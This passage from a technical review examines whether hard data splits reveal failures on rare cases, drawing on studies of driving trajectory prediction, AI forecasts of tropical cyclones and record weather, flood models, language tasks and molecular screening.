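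However, the reversal depends heavily on the Environments benchmark. Without it, the higher-quality model is also more stable in seven of the ten pairs, and Naive drops from first to fourth place in stability.

Naive's results on Environments are also suspicious. Its FDE was about 8.0 metres on the validation set and 7.7 on the test set, compared with 10.6 and 10.7 on the random split. Both splits divide the same scenarios, so an equally good model should have about the same average error over all of them. Naive's was about 25% lower on Environments, probably because that training run went better. A better run would raise Naive's stability and lower every other model's quality on Environments, since quality is measured relative to Naive. The near-reversal is therefore weak evidence of a general conflict between accuracy and robustness.

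The quality score has another drawback for safety. Wayformer's ratios on EgoSafeShift are between 4 and 5 for the three displacement measures but only about 0.87 for collisions, where it does worse than Naive. Because the score averages these ratios, the displacement measures dominate it. If Wayformer's collision rate on the test set had been twice as high, its quality on this benchmark would have fallen only from 3.26 to 3.21. The collision rates themselves are therefore more informative about dangerous cases.

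### Can training close the gap?

In *SafeShift*, Stoler and colleagues made three changes to try to reduce collisions on the hard test set without adding any of its scenes to training.

1. They multiplied each road user's contribution to the training error by its danger score. In the earlier braking example, the car behind (4.5) would count almost five times as much as the car in front (0.92).
2. They gave the model a danger score as an extra input, using the version that needs only past movement.
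3. They added a collision objective. The models give each predicted path a likelihood, and this objective rewards them for favouring the path that runs into the fewest other road users' recorded paths.

| Model | Training | FDE, test | Collision rate, validation | Collision rate, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | Standard | 1.59 m | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| MTR | With the changes | 1.91 m | 0.037 | 0.086 |
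| A-VRNN | Standard | 5.55 m | 0.042 | 0.099 |
| A-VRNN | With the changes | 4.94 m | 0.039 | 0.093 |

Collisions on the test set fell by 14% for MTR and 6% for A-VRNN. They fell about as much on the validation set, by 16% and 7%, so the changes made the models' paths collide less in general but did not close the gap between the two sets. MTR's collision rate was still 2.3 times as high on the test set as on the validation set. Ye and colleagues' remedy, which describes positions relative to the lane, lowered MTR's test collision rate by 1% and raised A-VRNN's by 4%.

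MTR's improvement came with a 20% higher FDE. Stoler and colleagues think this is because MTR already learns to favour the path closest to the recorded one, and the collision objective conflicts with that. A-VRNN's FDE improved by 11%, but its standard version had done unusually badly on the hard split, even on the validation set, so some of the gain may reflect a poor training run for the standard version.

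One objection is that the danger score both selects the test set and guides the training. No test scenes leak into training, but the model learns to focus on exactly the features that define the test. It might do no better on dangerous scenes chosen by another rule.

Stoler and colleagues partly answer the objection with their breakdown for MTR. Using the scores without the collision objective raised the collision rate by 3%, so training on the scores isn't enough to do well on the test. But they may still contribute to the result, because the collision objective lowered the rate by 7% alone and by 14% when combined with the scores. Testing the same trained models on scenes selected by a different measure of danger would show whether the scores contribute.

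Another problem is that the collision objective trains the model on almost the same quantity that the test measures. A predictor could lower its collision rate by learning to prefer harmless paths, and so give the car less warning.

### Modules for new combinations

As a remedy, *LongComp* adds a set of small networks, or modules, to the middle of MTR. Another network takes numerical descriptions of the road user's own situation and of the people around it, and sets how much each module contributes. This is intended to help the model handle a new combination, such as a left turn with a cyclist approaching, by mixing modules that learned about each part separately. *LongComp* also trains the model to estimate Kalman difficulty. Together, the two additions make MTR less than 5% larger.

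With both additions, the reported gaps fall from 5.0% to 2.8% in the closed world and from 14.7% to 11.5% in the open world. But the 2.8% and 11.5% figures compare the improved model's test error with the original model's validation error. The improved model also has a lower validation error, and measured against that, its average gap is about 7% in the closed world, larger than the original 5.0%, and about 13% in the open world.

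The improvement is still useful, since the FDE on the test sets fell by about 3% in both settings. As with *SafeShift*, training made the model somewhat better everywhere rather than specifically better at what it hadn't seen. It's also unclear which addition was responsible. In the closed world, estimating the difficulty alone cut the reported gap to 2.4%, slightly smaller than the gap with both additions. In the open world, the same step alone raised the gap to 15.3%. These differences are small and inconsistent enough that ruling out chance would require repeated training runs.

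The objection to *SafeShift* applies here in a weaker form. The held-out situations are chosen by Kalman difficulty, which the model also learns to estimate. However, the test measures the error of the predicted paths, so estimating difficulty well doesn't directly improve the score.

### Learning more from the hard cases available

Other researchers leave the hard cases in the training data and try to make models learn more from them. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao et al., 2026) rates each example by how badly an existing model predicts it, how close the road users are to a collision, and how complicated the movement is. During training, the model learns to place examples with similar features close together in its internal representation, focusing on those it still places badly. This is meant to keep rare manoeuvres distinct from common ones.

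On the 1% of nuScenes cases where an existing model made its largest errors, *SAIL*'s final error after two seconds was 1.58 metres, 29% lower than the next best method's 2.22 metres. Its average error along the path was only 4% lower. Outside the hardest 5% of cases, that average was 0.16 metres, slightly worse than the best competitor's 0.14. When Rao and colleagues instead selected the 1% of cases with the highest collision risk and predicted six seconds ahead, *SAIL*'s final error was 9% lower than a different competitor's. The large gain on hard-to-predict cases therefore doesn't imply an equally large gain on dangerous ones.

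Repeating hard examples more often can worsen predictions on other cases. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* reports a comparison with MTR on Waymo data. Repetition lowered the average error on the hardest 1% of cases from 7.71 to 7.02 metres, but raised the FDE over all cases from 0.806 to 0.823 metres. The paper's own method generates new versions of the scenes that the model gets wrong, keeping the badly predicted road user's movement close to the recording and varying what the others do. This reduced the error on the hardest cases to 5.87 metres and the overall FDE to 0.773 metres.

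Both methods train on hard cases, so neither result shows that a model can handle hard cases that were absent from its training data. The results are more relevant to a developer preparing a final model, who has no reason to leave useful data out of training.

Artificial examples may help with dangers that hardly occur in the recordings. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into camera images from real drives, directly in the car's path. They tested six models that plan the car's own movement. Even in the best case, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, the most successful model chose an unsafe path 62% of the time. Brief extra training on edited scenes then taught one of the weaker models to brake hard, including for kinds of object it hadn't trained on and in entirely real scenes. Its ordinary driving got only slightly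 worse.

Training on simulated near misses may work less well for trajectory prediction than for planning, because predicting other people's paths is a different task from planning the car's own. Researchers could test this by adding simulated near misses to the training set of a hard split and keeping the recorded ones for the test set.

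## Is the drop caused by harder cases or by their absence from training?

In *SafeShift*, MTR's collision rate more than doubled between the ordinary scenes and the most dangerous ones. The dangerous scenes may be harder for any model, or MTR may have done worse on them because the split kept such scenes out of its training data. A developer needs to know which, because adding dangerous scenes to the training data would help in the second case but do little in the first.

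A hard split can't separate these explanations, because it makes the test harder and removes hard cases from training at the same time. Some studies also shrink the training set by deleting hard cases from an existing one without replacing them. The splits in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* avoid this by always using 70% of the scenarios for training.

### Training with and without the hard cases

The remedy is to train several versions of a model and test them all on the same hard cases. Poh and colleagues did this for familiar and unfamiliar streets. For hard cases, the procedure is:

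1. Set aside some hard cases and some ordinary cases for testing only.
2. Train one version on all the remaining data, which still include hard cases.
3. Train another version on the same data without the hard cases.
4. Train a size-matched control, which keeps the hard cases but loses the same number of ordinary ones.
5. Compare the errors of all three versions on the test cases.

The errors in this table are invented.

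| Training data | Error on ordinary test cases | Error on hard test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Hard cases removed | 2.0 m | 3.6 m |
| Same number of ordinary cases removed | 2.1 m | 3.1 m |

A researcher with only a hard split would have only the middle row, and would report a gap of 1.6 metres. The other rows divide that gap into three parts:

3.6 − 2.0 = (3.0 − 2.0) + (3.1 − 3.0) + (3.6 − 3.1) = 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.5

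Difficulty accounts for 1.0 metre, because even the version trained on everything did that much worse on the hard cases. The smaller training set accounts for 0.1 metres, and the absence of hard cases for 0.5. If the version trained on everything had also scored 3.6 metres on the hard cases, difficulty would account for the whole gap, and the middle row would be the same.

"Difficulty" here means difficulty given the data available. A version trained on ten times as many hard cases might get its error down to 2.5 metres, so scarcity may account for part of the 1.0 metre attributed to difficulty. The result also depends on how researchers build the control. Removing only ordinary cases keeps every hard case and raises their share of the training data. Removing cases at random from the whole set would also remove some hard cases, which would probably make the estimated effect of absence smaller.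 Each version needs several training runs to allow for chance variation.

### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran this experiment with FourCastNet, an AI weather model. FourCastNet takes 20 atmospheric variables across the globe, predicts their values six hours later, and repeats the step on its own output to forecast several days ahead. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The team trained it on data from 1979–2015 and tested it on data from 2018–2023.

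Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale, and a pressure below 970 hPa to Category 5. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. Each sample is a snapshot of the whole world, so this also removed the weather everywhere else at those times, and it reduced the training data by a quarter. To control for the loss of data, they made a second training set by removing the same share of samples at random from those without strong tropical storms.

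They also built two training sets that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin, the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of the five training sets, using different random starting values, for 25 models in all. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms. Each model made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions, which gives 5,100 forecasts per training set.

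| Removed from training | Storms tested | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 20 | Storms strengthened, but usually not enough |
| A quarter of the samples, none with strong tropical storms | All 20 | Much the same |
| All samples with strong tropical storms (also a quarter) | All 20 | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Samples with strong storms in the Western Pacific | Those in the Western Pacific | All strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
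| Samples with strong storms in the North Atlantic | Those in the North Atlantic | All strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical example. Its winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to 960 hPa, according to a later article by Sun and colleagues. The models trained on strong storms predicted the intensification about a day late, but almost all their forecasts went below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Someone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

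Over all 20 storms, the models trained without strong storms did reasonably well for about a day if the forecast began while the storm was still weak. Once the real pressure approached 988 hPa, the lowest in their tropical training data, the predicted intensification slowed sharply. When the forecast began with a storm already below that pressure, they predicted it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

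The control shows that the smaller training set didn't cause the drop, because removing a quarter of the data made no visible difference when the strong storms stayed in. Some of the error occurs because strong storms are harder to predict, since even the models trained on all the data made them too weak. Most of it occurs because the strong storms were missing from training.

The usual scores showed none of this. The models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1–2 storms. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others did, probably because large-scale winds steer a storm and those winds aren't rare.

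### What the missing storms had to resemble

The training data without strong tropical storms still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often get that low, but these examples didn't help. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, and their strongest winds blow close to the centre. Storms at higher latitudes grow from a different atmospheric instability, and their low pressure often comes with fairly weak winds. Extreme values of one variable in the training data are therefore not enough if the other conditions are different.

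Training on strong tropical storms from other oceans helped. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the models that had never trained on a strong storm there did about as well as those trained on everything. They did worse on the other 10, and Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because they had fewer strong storms to learn from overall. That seems plausible, as the Western Pacific accounts for about half of the samples removed in the full experiment. A control that removed the same number of strong storms, spread across all basins, would show how much of the drop comes from having no strong Western Pacific storms in training and how much from having fewer strong storms overall.

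Sun and colleagues also checked whether the failure came from physically unrealistic forecasts. In a real tropical cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards roughly balances the forces that push it outwards. The forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the model had trained on strong storms. So the broken balance can't be the main reason why one set of models failed and the other didn't.

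The experiment is convincing about FourCastNet and tropical cyclones, but it is less clear how far the result extends. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way. However, training each of the 25 models took about a week on four graphics processors, so they tested only one design. The models had trained on no storms stronger than Category 2 in the tropics and were tested on Category 5, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would forecast storms only slightly stronger than those in their training data.

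### Extreme but not hard

Some extreme weather is no harder to predict than ordinary weather. *ClimateLearn* (Nguyen, Jewik and colleagues, 2023) built an "extreme" temperature test from the places and times where the seven-day average was above the local 95th percentile or below the 5th. It compared the errors of three neural networks on this test and on the ordinary one. The table gives their typical errors in degrees, along with those of a forecast that assumes no change.

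| Time ahead and test | ResNet | U-Net | ViT | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours, ordinary | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2.76 |
| 6 hours, extreme | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 2.99 |
| 1 day, ordinary | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 2.13 |
| 1 day, extreme | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.78 |
| 3 days, ordinary | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.71 | 2.99 |
| 3 days, extreme | 1.33 | 1.43 | 1.55 | 2.42 |

When forecasting one and three days ahead, every network did better on the extremes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the temperature keeping its usual relation to the input, even when the temperature itself was unusual. In the middle of a heatwave, the input already shows that it is hot, and tomorrow will probably be hot too. The "no change" forecast improves for the same reason.

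The extremes stayed in the training data, so the result doesn't show what happens when they are left out. They were also fairly mild. Watson (2022), in *Machine learning applications for weather and climate need greater focus on extremes*, points out that many studies call anything above the 90th to 99th percentile of daily data extreme, although such events occur every 10 to 100 days. Traffic scenes chosen by a percentage cut-off may also be mild. A simple forecast such as "no change" takes almost no compute and can show whether the chosen cases are hard before anyone trains a large model.

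### Floods that the model had not trained on

Evidence from river-flow prediction suggests that the drop comes more from the cases being harder than from their absence from training. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) studied 498 river basins in the United States. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which predicts a river's flow from a year of daily weather, and a variant that can't create or destroy water. They compared both with the Sacramento model, an older method that represents the water stored in the soil.

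They ranked floods by return period, the average time between floods at least that large on the same river. In one experiment, the models trained on every year from 1981 to 1995. In another, they trained only on years whose largest flood had a return period of five years or less. Both experiments tested the models on floods from 1996 to 2014, including 84 with an estimated return period above 100 years.

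Frame, Kratzert and colleagues corrected the published comparison in a 2023 corrigendum. Their code had begun each year on 10 January instead of 1 October, so the data had not been divided as described. In the original paper, the Sacramento model had deteriorated faster than the networks as floods became rarer. In the corrected results, all three models deteriorate at a similar rate, and the pattern is consistent with the one from the ordinary split. They also state that the restricted training set covered 13 years per river, close to the 15 in the ordinary split, so sample size is unlikely to matter much.

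Predictions got worse for rarer floods whether or not the training data included large ones, so most of the deterioration seems to come from rarer floods being harder to predict. But this only compares trends, and the team doesn't give the difference in error for each size of flood, so leaving large floods out of training could still have a moderate effect. The US National Water Model did best on floods with return periods above 25 years, but the comparison isn't fair because its developers had tuned it on a continuous period that didn't exclude extremes.

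Watson describes another flood study, in which Nevo and colleagues withheld the worst flood in each of several river basins in India and Bangladesh, along with any flood that came within 30 centimetres of it. Median performance was similar on the withheld floods and typical ones, although a few predictions were poor. Without a drop, there is usually nothing to attribute to either the difficulty of the cases or their absence from training. But the data covered only five years, so the worst flood was often not very extreme.

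Two differences may explain why the river models did better than FourCastNet. Frame and colleagues set the five-year limit separately for each river but trained one network on all of them. A flow that is unprecedented on one river may be ordinary on another, so the network could learn from it there, much as training on strong Atlantic storms helped FourCastNet forecast strong Pacific ones. The river models also receive the rain that actually fell, whereas FourCastNet has to predict how the storm will grow.

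An LSTM can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with which floods it trained on. Each of its internal outputs h₁, h₂, … lies between −1 and 1. If the last step is a weighted sum of these outputs, the predicted flow is

ŷ = b + Σ wₖhₖ ≤ b + Σ |wₖ|

where b and the weights wₖ are fixed after training. However much rain falls, the prediction can't exceed the limit on the right. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained such a network on 196 Swiss catchments and exposed it to extreme rainfall. The network had a ceiling of this kind, and it was well below the most extreme values in the training data. Training with and without large floods would reveal little difference here, because both versions would hit a ceiling. The method would count the failure as difficulty, although a network with another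 structure might not have it.

### Generating storms beyond the training data

StormGen, the rainfall generator from Tsao and colleagues, is a more direct counterexample to the hurricane result. For each of the 96 storm windows withheld from training, it received the opening hours of rain and generated 32 possible continuations. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of these continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak intensity. This share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

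However, Tsao and colleagues also gave StormGen a setting for extreme storms, defined from the training data. FourCastNet had to predict from the weather alone that a storm would become extreme, whereas StormGen only had to generate a plausible storm of the requested kind. StormGen also tends to make storms too long and too wet, which helps it generate storms beyond the range of its training data. Given one hour of Hurricane Harvey's rain, it produced a median forecast of 268 millimetres in 24 hours for two watersheds near Houston, compared with 168 in the reference data.

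Tsao and colleagues did not train a second version with the 96 windows included. A 34% match rate for such a version would mean that leaving the windows out of training had no effect, while a 60% match rate would mean the effect was large. Some other parts of the paper, including the comparison with a rival rainfall model, use constructed examples instead of measured results, so they are weaker evidence than the hurricane experiment.

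### Record-breaking weather

Later studies have tested AI weather models on weather records broken after the models' training period. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by more. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural weakness in extrapolation.

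Van Velthoven and colleagues object that an ideal forecast could show the same pattern. Each of the three AI models gives a single forecast, close to the average of all the ways the weather could develop. Suppose (with invented numbers) that such a forecast captures 80% of the variance in temperature and that everything follows a bell curve. On days that turn out 10 degrees warmer than normal, the average forecast will be 8 degrees above normal, and on days 15 degrees warmer, it will be 12. The shortfall grows from 2 to 3 degrees, even though the forecast is right on average whenever it predicts 8 or 12. This happens because choosing days by their outcome selects days when the unpredictable part of the weather also pushed the temperature up.

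This affects any hard split that selects cases by what happened next, and it is another reason to compare versions of the same model. Sun and colleagues chose their storms by how strong they became, which may explain part of the error in every version. It can't explain the difference between versions, because they tested every version on the same storms.

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that together give the chance of a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these with the main European physics-based ensemble on record heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. The figures for the AI ensembles were 9–17% and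 11–21%. A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based figure down to 9–16%, so much of that ensemble's problem was that its forecasts covered too narrow a range. The AI ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year. For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew as records were broken by larger margins, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many extreme records. For wind, the advantage shrank as the margin grew. In a separate check on single forecasts for 2020, changing only the data used as the truth reversed the ranking of models.

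Two more papers also suggest that the result depends on how the models are compared. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes conflicting results to differences in data, definitions and measures of error. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical adjustment to every model and found that two of the AI models Zhang and colleagues had tested gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record levels.

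A physics-based model can serve as a rough measure of difficulty, because it uses the same equations for record-breaking weather as for ordinary weather. If AI models struggled with records mainly because such events were absent from training, they should do worse relative to the physics-based model the further an event exceeds the previous record. That happened for wind but not for heat. The measure is imperfect because physics-based models have their own errors in extreme weather. Also, none of these studies retrained a model with the record-breaking events included.

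The heat results are consistent with the hurricane experiment. A temperature that breaks the April record in one town may be normal there in July, or in April a few hundred kilometres further south. The training data contain many such days, so predicting a local record is more like predicting a Pacific storm after training on Atlantic ones than predicting a Category 5 storm after training on nothing above Category 2.

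### A rough check for driving

*SafeShift*, *LongComp* and *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* don't report how models trained with and without the hard cases perform on the same hard cases. But *SafeShift*'s published collision rates allow a rough check that Stoler and colleagues did not make. The hard split put 20% of the scenes in the test set. The model's collision rates on the easy and hard scenes, weighted 80 to 20, should average about the same as the rate of a model trained on a random split if leaving the hard scenes out of training did no harm, and higher if it did.

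| Paths | Easy scenes | Hard scenes | Weighted 80/20 | Random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| A-VRNN | 0.042 | 0.099 | 0.053 | 0.058 |
| Recorded | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

For both models, the weighted average is slightly lower than the random-split rate. This suggests that difficulty explains most of the rise from 0.044 to 0.100, and that MTR would have collided nearly as often on the dangerous scenes even if it had trained on similar ones.

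The last row tests the check itself. Recorded paths don't depend on training, so their weighted average should match the random-split rate, but it is also too low. Rounding may be responsible. Another likely reason is that the published rates weight vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists equally, and the hard scenes may contain more than 20% of some of these groups. Weighting the hard scenes at about 30% would bring all three rows close to their random-split rates, again with no sign that leaving those scenes out of training does harm. Given the rounding, the right weight could be nearly 40%, in which case their absence from training could explain up to about a fifth of MTR's rise.

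That limit assumes the two versions of MTR do equally well on easy scenes. The version from the hard split trained on more easy scenes, so it may collide less in them, which would lower the weighted average and hide some of the harm. The two versions also come from separate training runs. The same calculation on final displacement error gives 1.59 metres for MTR, the same as its random-split error, but 5.32 metres for A-VRNN, whose random-split error is 4.67 metres. A-VRNN's difference is probably due at least partly to a seemingly poor training run on the hard split.

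*LongComp* offers some evidence that absence from training matters. Its gap was larger for missing situations than for new combinations, although Kalman difficulty rose about equally in both settings. This evidence is weak because the errors on the two test sets were close. Stoler and colleagues could get a clearer answer by comparing both models on the road users who appear in both test sets.

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* makes a similar comparison possible without any new training. Its random test set has about 6,750 scenarios, and around 1,000 should also be in the test set of the most dangerous scenes. The models from the random and hard splits had training sets of the same size, and neither trained on those 1,000 scenarios, but only the random-split model trained on other dangerous scenes. The difference between their errors on the 1,000 would therefore estimate the effect of leaving dangerous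 scenes out of training. However, most of the 1,000 probably overlap with scenarios in the random split's training set, which would make training on dangerous scenes look more useful than it is. To avoid that, researchers would have to assign each recording entirely to training or testing and retrain both models.

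## Do hard splits predict performance on new data better than random splits?

To find out which split better predicts performance on new data, researchers score a model under each split, score it again on examples used in neither training nor testing, and check which split's score was closer to the new one. Two teams of language researchers have done this and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they meant different things by "new data".

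### Text from other sources and later dates

Søgaard and colleagues compared a random split with two hard ones, the longest-sentence and maximum-distance splits, on seven language tasks. The new samples were texts that a user would expect the models to handle. A program that labels nouns, verbs and other parts of speech was trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and then tested on reports from the Xinhua news agency. In two tasks, the models were trained on one collection of books and tested on another. The emoji predictor was tested on tweets from the day after its training data ended, and the models for the two headline tasks were tested on headlines from a later year.

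Most of the scores are error reductions,

r = (p − b) / (1 − b)

where p is the model's score and b is the score from guessing (or, for writing headlines, from copying the article's first sentence). A model that gets 90% right where guessing gets 50% has an r of 0.8. Rating translations is the exception, as its score is an error and lower is better.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Maximum distance | New data |
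|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Spotting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying headlines | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Rating translations (error) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

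The random split overestimated performance on new data for all seven tasks. Its scores had a mean squared difference of 0.030 from the new-data scores, compared with 0.015 for the split that held out the longest sentences and 0.011 for the maximum-distance split. The overestimate was largest on the swapped-words task, where the model made about 80% fewer errors than guessing under the random split but only 45% fewer on new books. If guessing gets half the answers right, accuracy fell from 90% to about 72%.

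Squaring weights large errors heavily, and the two book tasks account for almost nine tenths of the random split's total. On the other five tasks, the mean squared difference is about 0.005 for the random split, 0.009 for the longest-sentence split and 0.004 for the maximum-distance split. Most of the hard splits' advantage therefore comes from the two tasks that move between book collections. For tweets written one day later, the random split's estimate was the closest of the three.

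Even the maximum-distance split was too optimistic on four of the seven tasks. Søgaard and colleagues take this as evidence against the covariate shift assumption, which holds that new data contain the same kinds of input in different proportions, and that the right answers for each input stay the same. Under that assumption, a developer can forecast the new error by reweighting the old one:

R_new = E_old[w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y)], with w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

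The hypothetical model from earlier fails on 1% of ordinary cases and 30% of hard ones. If hard cases rise from 2% to 10% of the data, its forecast failure rate rises from 1.58% to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%.

The results on the seven tasks don't quite refute the assumption, because the procedure only approximates the maximum distance, and the most distant test set isn't necessarily the one with the most errors. On both book tasks, holding out the longest sentences gave lower scores than maximum distance did, so some other split of the old data might have been even harder.

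But splitting old data differently cannot add what the data lack. Søgaard and colleagues also trained one headline-writing model on articles from 1994–1998 and another on a similar number from 1999–2003, then tested both on articles from 2004. On a measure of word pairs shared with the real headline, the model trained on older articles scored 0.161 and the one trained on newer articles scored 0.208, while copying the first sentence scored 0.110. Using training data five years older therefore removed about half of the model's advantage over copying. Part of the reason was that newspapers had increasingly written "US" instead of "U.S.", which changed the correct headline for the same kind of article.

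### New words from the same collection

*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (Liu and Dorr, 2024) tests models on a narrower task, splitting words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". It covers 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered. For each language, Liu and Dorr set aside 10% to 50% of the words as new data. They divided the rest 9 to 1 into training and test sets, either at random or by maximum distance, and repeated the process many times with four types of model. The table shows the average F1 scores of the most accurate type.

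| How they chose the new words | How they split the rest | Test score | Score on new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| At random | Maximum distance | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Maximum distance | At random | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Maximum distance | Maximum distance | 0.67 | 0.59 |

When the new words were a random sample, the random split predicted the score on them almost perfectly, and the hard split underestimated it. This was almost inevitable, because the random split's test words and the new words were both drawn at random from one collection, so their average scores could differ only by chance. Liu and Dorr would have preferred new words from other kinds of text, but they couldn't find suitable data for these languages.

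When they instead chose new words that were unlike the rest, the hard split predicted performance better than the random split. Averaged over the four types of model, its test score was 0.09 too high, compared with 0.15 for the random split. The comparison somewhat favours the hard split, because the same procedure created the split and picked the new words. A hard split should predict best when new data differ from the training data in the same way its test set does.

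The two studies' findings on the size of the score are compatible. A random split predicts the score well when the new data resemble the old, and a hard split tends to predict it better when they don't.

They disagree more about ranking models. Liu and Dorr checked how often four types of model finished in the same order on the test set and on new words. With randomly chosen new words, the order matched in 91.47% of cases for random splits and 90.26% for hard ones. With dissimilar new words, the figures were 78.67% and 75.79%. Random splits predicted the order slightly better even in the setting where their scores were furthest off. However, one type of model was well ahead of the other three on average, and Liu and Dorr counted two orders as the same if they differed only in the closely matched middle pair. Both made a match more likely, so the result is weak evidence about choosing between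 models of similar quality.

Søgaard and colleagues give an example in which the scores are closer. Removing one component from their part-of-speech program lowered its random-split score from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised its score on Xinhua reports from 0.927 to 0.930. They call the improvement significant, but it is a single reversal, and the gain is only 0.003.

Another advantage of random splits, according to Liu and Dorr, is that models trained on them usually did better on new words. In the table, the scores on dissimilar words are 0.65 and 0.59. This advantage matters only if developers don't retrain the model on all the data after the test.

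### Families of molecules

Chemists have more ways of splitting data than language researchers do, and some can check their splits against later results. Their models use a molecule's structure to predict properties such as whether it dissolves in water or stops cancer cells from growing. Laboratories tend to make molecules in families, changing a few atoms at a time, so a random split usually leaves close relatives of the test molecules in the training set.

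A scaffold split is meant to prevent this. It reduces each molecule to its scaffold, which is its rings and the links between them, and puts all molecules with the same scaffold on the same side of the split. But two different scaffolds can be almost identical. Benzene and pyridine are both six-atom rings and differ in only one atom, yet a scaffold split may put molecules built on benzene in the test set and nearly identical molecules built on pyridine in the training set.

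Cluster splits compare whole molecules instead. A program lists the small arrangements of atoms that occur in each molecule and calculates the Tanimoto similarity of a pair:

T = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the numbers of arrangements in the two molecules, and c is the number they share. If the molecules have 40 and 50 arrangements and share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. Butina clustering groups molecules whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. A UMAP split first compresses each molecule's list into a few numbers, using a method meant to keep similar molecules together, and then groups the molecules by those numbers.

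Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025), in *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, compared these methods on 33,118 molecules that a US government programme had tested on 60 cancer cell lines. They divided the molecules into seven groups by each method and held out each group in turn. The similarity between a test molecule and the most similar training molecule averaged 0.717 for the random split, 0.625 for the scaffold split, 0.417 for Butina clusters and 0.375 for UMAP clusters. By this measure, the scaffold split was closer to the random split than to either cluster split.

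Guo and colleagues then took the 100 molecules that each model ranked highest and counted how many strongly inhibited the cells. On one breast cancer line, a random forest, which averages many simple decision trees, had a hit rate of 97% under the random split and 43% under the UMAP split. A neural network called GEM went from 94% to 67%. Over all 60 lines, too, the random forest had the better median hit rate under random and Butina splits, and GEM had the better one under UMAP splits. GEM had already been trained on the structures of 20 million other molecules, without their test results, so the held-out families may have differed less from its training data.

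A laboratory would therefore choose a different model depending on the split. Guo and colleagues call the UMAP split more realistic because commercial libraries contain many molecules unlike those in the training data. This is reasonable, but they did not test new molecules from such a library in the laboratory. Their experiment shows that the UMAP split is harder and changes which model performs best, but not whether it predicts later hit rates better.

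Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction*, relay two objections from another chemist, Walters: compressing the lists loses some information about how similar the molecules are, and the resulting groups can differ greatly in size, which makes scores less stable. Guo and colleagues' seven UMAP groups ranged from 1,801 to 7,620 molecules. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) describes a way to control for group size in a different hard split. The method forms one set of groups and splits them into training and test sets twice, once by an ordinary scaffold procedure and once by holding out the most remote groups. Both test sets contain about 20% of the molecules.

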